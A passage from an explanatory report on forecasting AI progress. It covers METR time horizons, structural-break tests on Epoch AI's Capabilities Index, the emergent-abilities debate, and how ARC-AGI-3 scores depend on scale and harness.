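| Correct for errors in task lengths | About −30% for leading models, possibly 0% to −60% |

Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on several public machine-learning tasks, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. Without the public tasks, the model's horizon drops from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, though the lower figure depends on very few results. The difference is about three months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

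Errors in task lengths are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. When no human time was available and a researcher had to guess, the factor is four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the horizons without this error, METR added more error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backwards. The uncertainty is large, since adding an equivalent amount of error sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

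These choices are not random draws, unlike a model's attempts at a task, so there is no natural way to turn the table into a standard deviation. Their effects also don't cancel out, because nearly all the choices lower the horizons of recent models and affect older models less. Adopting several would therefore lower the current level and flatten the trend.

Data can settle some modelling choices. METR fitted each curve with one family of tasks left out, then used it to predict the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian started from that version, allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with human time, and improved the predictions further. METR had found that estimates from reasonable alternatives generally stayed within its confidence intervals, but some of Nguyen and Fithian's fall outside them, mostly for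 older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The intervals therefore do not cover the effect of modelling choices everywhere on the chart.

### How the spread grows with distance

How much a forecast should widen further into the future depends on whether past surprises fade or persist. Let *y* be the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, so that one unit is one doubling, and let *e* be a random shock with variance σ².

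In one simple model, scores scatter around a stable line:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + e_t, \qquad \text{forecast variance } k \text{ periods ahead} = \sigma^2$$

A model that lands above the line has no effect on where later models land. If the forecaster knows the line, the forecast variance is the same for next month as for next decade. If the forecaster has to estimate the line, the variance also includes errors in its height and slope, as in the five-model example, so it grows with the forecast horizon. If shocks instead fade gradually, with a fraction *φ* of each deviation surviving into the next period, the variance around a known line grows at first and then levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²).

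In a random walk with drift, shocks accumulate:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + b + e_t, \qquad \text{forecast variance } k \text{ periods ahead} = k\,\sigma^2$$

Each period's progress is the average step *b* plus a shock that later models keep. After *k* periods, *k* independent shocks have added up, so the variance is *k* times as large and the standard deviation grows with the square root of *k*. If the forecaster estimates *b* from *n* past steps, the estimate has a variance of σ²/n. This error repeats in every future step, and the total variance becomes

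$$\sigma^2\left(k + \frac{k^2}{n}\right)$$

The spread of a random walk counts as variation, even though every shock is permanent, because the shocks all come from the same distribution and past data show their usual size.

To compare the two models, suppose σ is 0.25 doublings in both, and a measure has one result per quarter for three years (13 results and 12 steps).

| Distance of the forecast | Standard deviation, stable line | Standard deviation, random walk |
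|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.29 doublings | 0.26 doublings |
| 1 year | 0.32 doublings | 0.58 doublings |
| 4 years | 0.48 doublings | 1.53 doublings |

The stable line and the random walk give nearly the same forecast for the next quarter, but four years ahead the random walk's spread is three times as wide. After an unusually good AI model, the stable-line forecast returns to the old line, while the random-walk forecast continues from the new score.

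A short data series rarely shows whether progress varies around a stable line or follows a random walk. The obvious test is the correlation between successive changes, which is zero in a random walk and −0.5 around a stable line, where a small gain tends to follow a large one as the next model falls back towards the line. METR's January 2026 trend used 11 models that set a new record when they appeared. That gives only ten changes, so the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, and even the difference between −0.5 and zero could easily be chance. If 80% of each deviation from the line carries over to the next model, the correlation is only −0.1, and distinguishing that from zero would take around 400 changes.

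Measurement error makes the test even harder to interpret, because the error in one model's score usually does not fully carry over to the next. Suppose true ability follows a random walk and each score has an independent error with the same variance as the shocks. The correlation between neighbouring changes is then about −0.33, which looks more like a stable line than a random walk. Epoch AI had a related problem with WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. The benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little for a strong test of whether progress changed.

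### From 12 hours to a working month

An illustrative calculation puts these pieces together. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the time horizon will reach 167 hours, about one month of human work, and starts from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. With a doubling time of four months,

$$\log_2\frac{167}{12} \approx 3.8 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 3.8 \times 4 \approx 15.2 \text{ months}$$

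which leads to May 2027. Scatter of half a doubling adds a standard deviation of 0.5 × 4 = 2 months. An error of 20% in the slope adds about 20% of 15.2, or 3 months. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2} \approx 3.6 \text{ months}$$

The middle 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the range is 15.2 ± 4.6 months, or about 11 to 20 months. That runs from around the start of 2027 to the autumn of that year.

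The only later figure fits this line. GPT-6 Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6, and a four-month doubling time gives 40 hours by then. That matches the working week The Information reported for recent models. One match is weak evidence, particularly since METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

The range is sensitive to how the forecaster treats the errors.

| Treatment of the errors | 80% range |
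|---|---|
| As calculated above | 11 to 20 months |
| Opus 4.6's own interval sets the uncertainty in the starting level | 9 to 21 months |
| Errors in level and slope always go in the same direction | 9 to 22 months |
| A shock of half a doubling arrives every quarter and persists | 8 to 22 months |

The second row applies to a forecaster who relies on that one measurement. Its interval of 5 to 66 hours implies a standard deviation of nearly one doubling, while a line through many models gives a better estimate of the current level. The third row is an extreme case of a common problem. Overestimating the newest models raises the estimated current level and steepens the line, and both errors make the forecast date too early. The last row uses the random walk.

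The central estimate is less certain than it appears in the table. Starting from the 7 hours and 11 minutes that METR obtained with unpublished tasks would add three months to every figure, even if the doubling time stayed the same.

All of these ranges assume that the process behind the scores does not change before the horizon reaches 167 hours. They allow for a 20% error in estimating a constant doubling time, but not for a doubling time that changes before then. The random walk allows for lasting shocks only if they are about as large as past ones.

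## What counts as a break, and how it depends on the scale

A lasting change in the process that produces the scores can take several forms, which move a forecast date by very different amounts. Some apparent changes disappear when a forecaster plots the same scores on a different scale.

### Kinds of departure from a trend

One regression equation covers the most common cases. Let *y* be a score at time *t*, and let *T* be the date on which something may have changed:

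$$y_t = a + b\,t + \omega P_t + \delta S_t + \lambda\,(t-T)\,S_t + e_t$$

As before, *a* and *b* define the line and *e* is the scatter. The switch *P* equals 1 at time *T* and 0 at all other times. The switch *S* equals 0 before *T* and 1 from *T* onward.

- An outlier is a single score that differs from the trend by *ω*. Later scores return to the old line, so this is variation and not a break.
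- A level shift moves every score from *T* onwards by *δ*, while the slope stays at *b*.
- A slope change turns the rate of progress from *b* into *b* + *λ*. It has no effect at time *T* itself, and its effect grows every month after that.

At time *T*, the outlier and level-shift indicators both equal 1 and the slope-change term is zero, so an outlier and a level shift explain a single unusual score equally well. Estimating all three effects requires scores from *T* and at least two later dates, and more scores to average out the scatter. Forecasters usually don't know *T*, so formal tests have to search for it.

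The scatter *e* can also grow or shrink while the line stays where it is. The central forecast still holds, but the old interval around it is too narrow or too wide. On a chart of record scores, more scatter can look like a level shift. Suppose five companies each release a model every quarter, and the scores vary around a common average with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five will typically be about 3.5 points above the average. If the standard deviation doubles, the best will typically be about 7 points above it, so the record rises by about 3.5 points even though the average model is no better.

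Under smooth curvature, the rate of progress changes a little all the time, as it would with an added term in *t*², so there is no break date *T*. If the rate rises evenly from 10 points a year to 20 over two years, the total gain is 30 points. The gain is the same if the rate instead jumps from 10 to 20 after one year. The two paths never differ by more than 2.5 points in those two years, which is less than the typical scatter of one model on the ECI. Two years later the curve is 10 points ahead, because its slope has kept rising.

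Real changes can combine several terms of the equation. Epoch AI fits one line to leading reasoning models and another to leading non-reasoning models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line started at 137.3, while the non-reasoning line had reached 132.6. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. The jump, *δ*, is therefore about 4.7 points and the change in slope, *λ*, is about 8 points a year, although the match to the equation is loose because the two kinds of model overlap for several months. The research group AI Impacts would express the jump in years of earlier progress, which here is about nine months.

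### A jump and a faster pace look alike at first

Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year and a forecaster wants to know when it will reach a score 30 points higher.

| What happens now | Calculation | Time to target |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 30 ÷ 15 = 2 years | 24 months |
| One-off jump of 5 points | (30 − 5) ÷ 15 ≈ 1.67 years | 20 months |
| Slope doubles | 30 ÷ 30 = 1 year | 12 months |

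A jump of 5 points equals four months of progress, so it brings any target forward by four months. Doubling the slope halves the wait, so it saves more time for distant targets. The two changes are still hard to tell apart in the first few months.

| Months after the change | Points above the old line after the jump | Points above the old line with a doubled slope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
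| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 15 |

After three months, the doubled slope puts scores only 3.75 points above the original trend line. For a leading model released on 3 September 2026, Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval extended 5.5 points above the trend line, so a single model could land 3.75 or 5 points above it without any break. After a year, the gap is 15 points, which ordinary scatter would almost never produce.

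After *m* months, the predictions of the two explanations differ by 1.25*m* − 5 points. The standard deviation is about 2.9 points, so with one model the difference reaches two standard deviations only after almost nine months. By then, if the slope has doubled, the target is little more than three months away. Averaging four models released at about the same time would halve the error and shorten the wait to a little over six months, provided their scatter is independent.

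### The same progress on different scales

Whether a trend bends can depend on the axis. A time horizon that doubles every four months is a straight line on a logarithmic axis but curves upward on a linear one. It might rise from 1 hour to 8 in the first year and from 8 to 64 in the second, a gain eight times as large. Someone who fitted a straight line to each year's hours would find an acceleration every year, although the doubling time never changed.

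A sharp kink is harder to remove by changing the scale. If a new scale is a smooth function *f*(*y*) of the old one, the speed of progress on the new scale is *f*′(*y*) times the old speed. This factor is the same just before and just after the kink, so a pace that suddenly doubles on one scale also doubles on the other. But models appear weeks or months apart, so if *f* is very steep in places, one or two models may cross the steep part, and steady progress on the old scale will look like a jump on the new one.

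Scores that count only complete successes are often steep in this way. If a model has to write a ten-digit answer, and each digit has the same independent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
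| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on the digits improves in equal steps, but the last step adds more to the pass-fail score than all the others combined. On a test with 100 questions, a model in the first row or two would usually score zero, which makes the later rise look even more sudden.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models gain abilities suddenly or only appear to because of how they are scored. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy jumped at 13 billion parameters (the numbers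 a model adjusts in training). Google's LaMDA showed a similar jump only at 68 billion.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most such jumps came from the scoring. In their model, the chance of getting one token (a short piece of text) right rises smoothly with the number of parameters *N*, and a correct answer needs *L* tokens in a row:

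$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left[\exp\!\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)\right]^{L}, \qquad \alpha < 0$$

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic performance with model size became a smooth rise when wrong digits were counted instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. More than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

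Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, but they doubted that it explained every case. Some later experiments support that doubt. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their test results with their loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On two collections of exam questions and two of mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually, which resembles a slope change more than a jump. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the right answer.

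Part of the suddenness comes from luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random starting values within each model size. At many sizes, the results split into a successful group and a failing group, even with a continuous measure of error. The share of successes grew gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. A company that trains one model of each size would see a jump at the first size where its run succeeded.

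*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the mechanism behind abrupt gains in ability, using small models of five sizes with ten training runs for each. The models abruptly learned to continue a repeated sequence, at different moments in different runs, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The jump coincided with changes in the attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model uses. Copying the new attention patterns into a version saved just before the jump recovered most of the ability.

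These experiments used far smaller models than today's best, and nobody trains a leading model dozens of times to measure how much the results vary by chance. The disagreement is also partly about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability is still emergent if a finer score shows continuous improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

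These jumps appear when single skills are plotted against model size or training time, not against calendar time. An index built from dozens of benchmarks averages over many skills that appear at different times, so it can rise steadily even if each skill appears abruptly.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the ECI in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. People solved all 135 of them, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, while every leading AI model scored below 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. Scores then rose very quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives the results from spring to early July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the next record, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra with the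 standard test software.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 | ARC-AGI-3 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 156.5 | 0.26% | −5.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 1.5% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | – | 62.7% | +0.5 |

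From GPT-5.4 to Opus 5, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose more than a hundredfold. But the ECI rose by 5 points in four and a half months, which is close to its usual pace.

Part of the contrast comes from the percentage scale. The last column shows log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score *p*. The logistic formula behind the ECI uses this scale, on which steady progress on a benchmark is a straight line. Each step in the table is larger than the one before in percentage points, from 0.2 to 32.5, but the last four steps are all between 1.3 and 1.7 in log-odds. A straight line through GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, extended to early September, would have predicted a score of about 5% if fitted to percentages and about 34% if fitted to log-odds. The log-odds prediction is much closer, though neither is accurate and a line through two points is a poor forecast anyway.

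The change of scale does not explain why the rise was so steep. Between GPT-5.4 and Opus 5, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose by about one unit of log-odds per ECI point. On OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test, they rose by only about 0.2 units per point between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.

The scoring rule contributes to the difference. For each level a model completes, the benchmark divides a person's action count by the model's and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1%. At low scores, squaring roughly doubles any change in log-odds.

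Companies may also have trained for this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzles, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The researcher who runs Witness considers this consistent with training on similar games, but his results do not show what data Anthropic used.

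The software around a model, which developers call a harness, can affect benchmark scores as much as the model does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old material instead of losing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 38.3% for these runs, against 7.8% in the official test. The first score is almost five times the second, so the tripling in OpenAI's title is presumably measured from another baseline. If the two figures are comparable, the settings added 2.0 units of log-odds, more than any step between models in the table. A chart that mixed the two kinds of run would show a level shift without any new model.

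Many reports made this mistake with Astra, which scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people compared this score with Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the more favourable harness.

OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who called Astra a "meaningful step change". Astra's gain was the largest so far in percentage points, but in log-odds it was smaller than the gains of Sol and Opus 5. The standard-harness scores are therefore weak evidence that Astra itself broke a trend. If the pace on this benchmark changed, it did so in the spring or early summer. The ECI shows no matching change.

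### Whether capability has a unit

The two measures give very different pictures of the same months, and a sceptic can argue that neither is right because general capability has no natural unit. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but not 50% better. The ECI has equal steps because Epoch assumes that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. Another curve might fit the results about as well and stretch some parts of the scale more than others. On this view, the data show which models are better but not by how much, so a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends partly on the chosen scale.

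Hours are also a poor unit of general capability. METR's revised estimates of the time horizon are 4 hours and 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. Measured in doublings of the time horizon, it accounts for 1.3 of the roughly 14 since GPT-2.

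The sceptic is right about the units, but forecasters can still get much of what they need. The date on which a measure reaches a threshold is the same on every scale that keeps the order of the scores. The scale affects only the extrapolation to that date, and forecasters can use past data to test which scale makes extrapolations more accurate.

When several measures bend at the same time, this suggests a common cause, because bends that came only from arbitrary scales would usually occur at different dates. The cause may be a change in testing. If evaluators all switched to harder reasoning problems in the same year, and those problems separated strong models more sharply, several measures could bend upwards while AI progress continued as before. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence of a change in AI progress when the measures use different tasks and scoring methods.

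### Paradigm shifts without breaks, and breaks without paradigm shifts

A paradigm shift can leave a measured trend unchanged. Suppose each new method adds 15 points to an index over a year and then stops helping, and researchers find another method every year. The index rises by 15 points a year despite the repeated paradigm shifts, and the trend would break in the first year without a new method.

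Even a shift that changes the trend may not be visible at first. Epoch AI's score for o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, is 136.6. That was within the 90% interval around the trend for models without reasoning, which reached up to 137.7 when o1-mini was released. Three months later, the full o1 model scored 142.7, well above the upper limit of 139.2. Epoch calculated these intervals afterwards, partly from models that came out after o1-mini, so a forecaster at the time would have had even less information.

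Breaks can also happen without a new method. A company might start increasing its spending on computing power faster, or a government might restrict it. Scaling up an existing design can be enough to cause a jump on a single test. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the design or the training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later scored above chance when Google scaled it from 62 to 540 billion parameters, without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested.

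A forecaster who counts past paradigm shifts to estimate how often trends break will include some shifts that changed no trend and miss breaks that had other causes.

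## Testing for a break: the acceleration of 2024

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until spring 2024, and by about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch AI estimated these rates by fitting two joined lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, even if the trend hasn't changed, because the second slope can fit some of the scatter. Tests for a break therefore compare the improvement in fit with the improvement expected from chance alone.

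### A date chosen in advance

The simplest test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, applies when the forecaster knows the date of the possible break before looking at the scores. It compares one line through all the scores with separate lines before and after that date:

$$F = \frac{(\mathrm{RSS}_1 - \mathrm{RSS}_2)/2}{\mathrm{RSS}_2/(n-4)}$$

RSS₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, RSS₂ is the sum around the two separate lines, and *n* is the number of scores. Two lines have four fitted parameters, two more than a single line. Without a break, *F* is usually close to 1.

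An obvious date to try is 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI's data contain 17 models that set a record when they appeared, nine before that date and eight from then on. A single line through these scores leaves a sum of squared residuals of 236. Separate lines leave 123 before the date and 10 after it, or 133 in total:

$$F = \frac{(236-133)/2}{133/13} \approx 5$$

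If nothing had changed, an *F* this large would come up about once in 40 times.

That figure is a little too favourable to a break. The test assumes equal scatter on both sides of the date, but the typical residual is 4.2 points before September 2024 and 1.3 points after. Epoch AI also warns that many pre-2023 scores are very uncertain. And people single out September 2024 partly because scores rose so quickly afterwards, so it is not really a date chosen in advance.

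### Searching over all dates

If the date of a possible break is unknown, researchers can repeat the Chow test at every possible date and keep the largest *F*. This search needs a stricter threshold because each extra date adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% threshold, 20 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The tests in this search overlap heavily, since moving the date past one model changes little, so the false alarm rate is lower than 64% but still well above 5%.

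Resampling can supply the right threshold. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used it on a benchmark of how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. The model under test proposes experiments on eight research problems, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. The main result is a compute multiplier, which compares the model with the best human attempt at each problem. A multiplier of 2 means the model reaches the same score in half the computing time.

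The researchers fitted a line to the logarithm of the multiplier for 17 leading models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. They then tested for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. The *F* statistic peaked at 26.5 for 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. To check whether chance could explain this peak, they created 3,000 artificial series without a break by adding randomly drawn residuals to the single line, and ran the same scan on each one. Fewer than one in a thousand had a peak as high. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months afterwards (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

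A second measure from the same runs shows how searching for a break date makes a high *F* more likely to occur by chance. The performance multiplier compares final scores and ignores how much computing time the model used. Its scan also peaked in December 2025, with an *F* of 7.2. In the standard tables, which assume a date chosen in advance, the probability of an *F* at least that high is about 0.8%, but the scan found a peak that high in 12% of the artificial series. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore kept a single trend for this measure, with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

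The two measures can give different results because they use different scales. Scores usually improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better final score can correspond to a large reduction in computing time. Steady gains in final scores can therefore appear as an acceleration in the compute multiplier.

The date of the break is also uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the problems and runs, the scan placed the break at GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and at GPT-5.4, released three months later, in another 20%. Without the two newest models, 82% of the resampled data sets still had a peak above the 5% threshold, compared with at least 91% in every other variation they tried.

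The artificial series scatter independently around a straight line. If AI progress is closer to a random walk, in which shocks accumulate, long stretches above or below a line are common even without a break, so the threshold should be even higher.

### Weighing fit against complexity

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gives each description of the data a single score, which is better if it is lower:

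$$\mathrm{BIC} = n \ln\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n} + k \ln n$$

The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds a penalty for each of the *k* fitted numbers. With 17 scores, two extra numbers are worth adding only if they reduce the sum of squared residuals by at least 28%. Epoch AI's two joined lines reduce it by 42%. The lines meet on 8 April 2024, and the slope is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

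Epoch AI published the BIC for the single line and the joined lines. The other two rows of this table come from fitting the same 17 scores.

| Description of the record scores | Fitted numbers | Sum of squared residuals | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 236 | 50.4 |
| Smooth curve (quadratic) | 3 | 179 | 48.5 |
| Two joined lines with a bend in April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Separate lines before and after 12 September 2024 | 4 | 133 | 46.3 |

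Raising *e* to half the difference between two BIC values gives roughly how many times better one description accounts for the data than the other. Epoch AI puts this ratio at 5.7 for the joined lines over the single line, so someone who started with even odds would give the bend a probability of 85%. But the ratio is only about 2 for the joined lines over the smooth curve, and 1.4 for the separate lines over the joined lines. The 17 scores are therefore decent evidence that progress sped up, but almost no evidence about whether it did so through a bend, a jump or a gradual curve.

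Even the ratio of 5.7 is probably too high, because BIC counts the date of the bend as one ordinary fitted parameter, although Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates.

Epoch AI also resampled the record scores 2,000 times, and the joined lines had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old pace. For METR's time horizons, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40% starting in October 2024.

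### Predicting later scores

A curve with many parameters can fit past scores closely and still predict badly. So another way to compare trends is to fit them only to early scores and check them against later ones. For example, a straight line through the nine records before September 2024 gives 140 for August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, scored 150.

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves in this way:

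| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| Single line | The pace is constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Reasoning models can start at a different level and improve at a different pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace changes once, if BIC favours a bend |
| Line with a logarithmic term | The pace keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises by the same amount every year |
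| Power law | The gain since the start grows as a power of time |
| Exponential | The pace rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | The score reaches infinity at a finite date |

Epoch AI fitted the curves to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and a measure from the WeirdML V2 benchmark.

For the ECI, Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024, recorded the curve's errors on later scores, then added one more observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. The researchers decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

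The researchers prepared the data in four ways because the choice of models can affect the result. One version included only record-setting models, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day. One held that score constant until the next record, and the other raised it evenly towards the next record so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The researchers also removed single observations or blocks of data to see whether a different curve would then perform best. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

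Separate trend lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not claim to know the exact growth rate.

On WeirdML V2, a single trend line with no break did best. The benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have accelerated because companies have not recently trained their models for these conditions. The data also cover only a short period before reasoning models, so the test may have missed a break.

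The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in abilities that are harder to check.

This comparison is stronger evidence than a good fit to past data because the fitted lines did not use the later scores. But it was not entirely blind, since the researchers knew roughly how those scores had turned out when they selected the candidate curves. The separate lines also depend on a classification of models that the researchers chose after reasoning models had become dominant.

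### The size of the acceleration

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, introduced the method behind the ECI and reached almost the same estimate. It found a break in April 2024, when progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to about 16 points a year on the ECI's scale. That is an increase by a factor of 1.95, just under the study's threshold of 2 for declaring an acceleration. The agreement is weak confirmation, since both analyses rely on largely the same benchmark results.

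The study also tested how quickly the method could detect an acceleration. The researchers simulated AI models whose abilities suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast, and generated noisy benchmark scores for them. They fitted two joined lines and counted an acceleration as detected once the new slope exceeded the old one by a chosen factor. With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace across all models took two to three months to detect. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection about four times slower, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

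This speed came with many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the method reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, 100 periods would produce 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so less than a quarter of the alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

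METR's estimates of the doubling time depend on how far back the data go. The table uses METR's figures from January 2026. The last column uses each doubling time to project forward from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 to September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Implied time horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 25 hours |
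| Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 62 hours |

Every row includes the models released since 2024, so the rows do not show three successive accelerations. Either a single bend or a smooth curve would make the doubling time fall as the starting date moves forward. The Information's report of about a working week for recent models is closest to the 131-day figure. The 89-day estimate uses the most recent data but the fewest models, so a few unusually good ones can affect it more.

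### Whether the acceleration began before o1

Epoch AI's first analysis gives a 90% interval for the date of the bend from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That interval ends more than three weeks before OpenAI released o1-preview, which suggests that something else had already sped up progress.

Models without reasoning improved faster after early 2024. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the best score among these models rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose by 11 points over the following year, up to the release of GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year that Epoch AI reports for non-reasoning models does not show this difference. One explanation is that training methods improved for all models in 2024. Another is that GPT-4 was an unusually large advance and other companies spent most of a year catching up, in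 which case the slow year makes the next one look like an acceleration.

But the estimated date is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI's method forces the two lines to meet. The separate line for reasoning models, extended back from September 2024, meets the non-reasoning line in February 2024. A jump and a faster pace that both began with o1 could therefore appear as a bend in early 2024.

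A change in the data also affects the estimated date of the acceleration. In the first analysis, Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record of 132.3 in May 2024, four points above the previous record. In the September 2026 data, the May version scores 127.2, and a version released in late September 2024 scores 132.7. The earlier data may have combined the two versions. Moving the record from May to September weakens the case for an acceleration before o1.

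Even an exact date for the break would not identify its cause. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, let models use more computing power when answering, and trained them to write out their reasoning. Any or all of these changes could have produced a bend in the record scores. Separating their effects would require experiments that change one at a time, such as testing the same model with and without written reasoning.

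### A change in the tests

Several measures could also have accelerated together because of how researchers test models. The ECI and Epoch AI's mathematics index share some benchmarks, so their agreement adds little evidence. METR's tasks are separate, so the acceleration on its measure is the best evidence that the ECI's acceleration is not just an artefact of its benchmarks.

Companies might also train their models for well-known benchmarks, which would raise scores without a matching gain in ability. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating each model's ability twice, once from recent benchmarks that AI companies report and once from recent benchmarks that they don't. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two months of progress at the pace since April 2024. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so this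 small gap may be due to chance.

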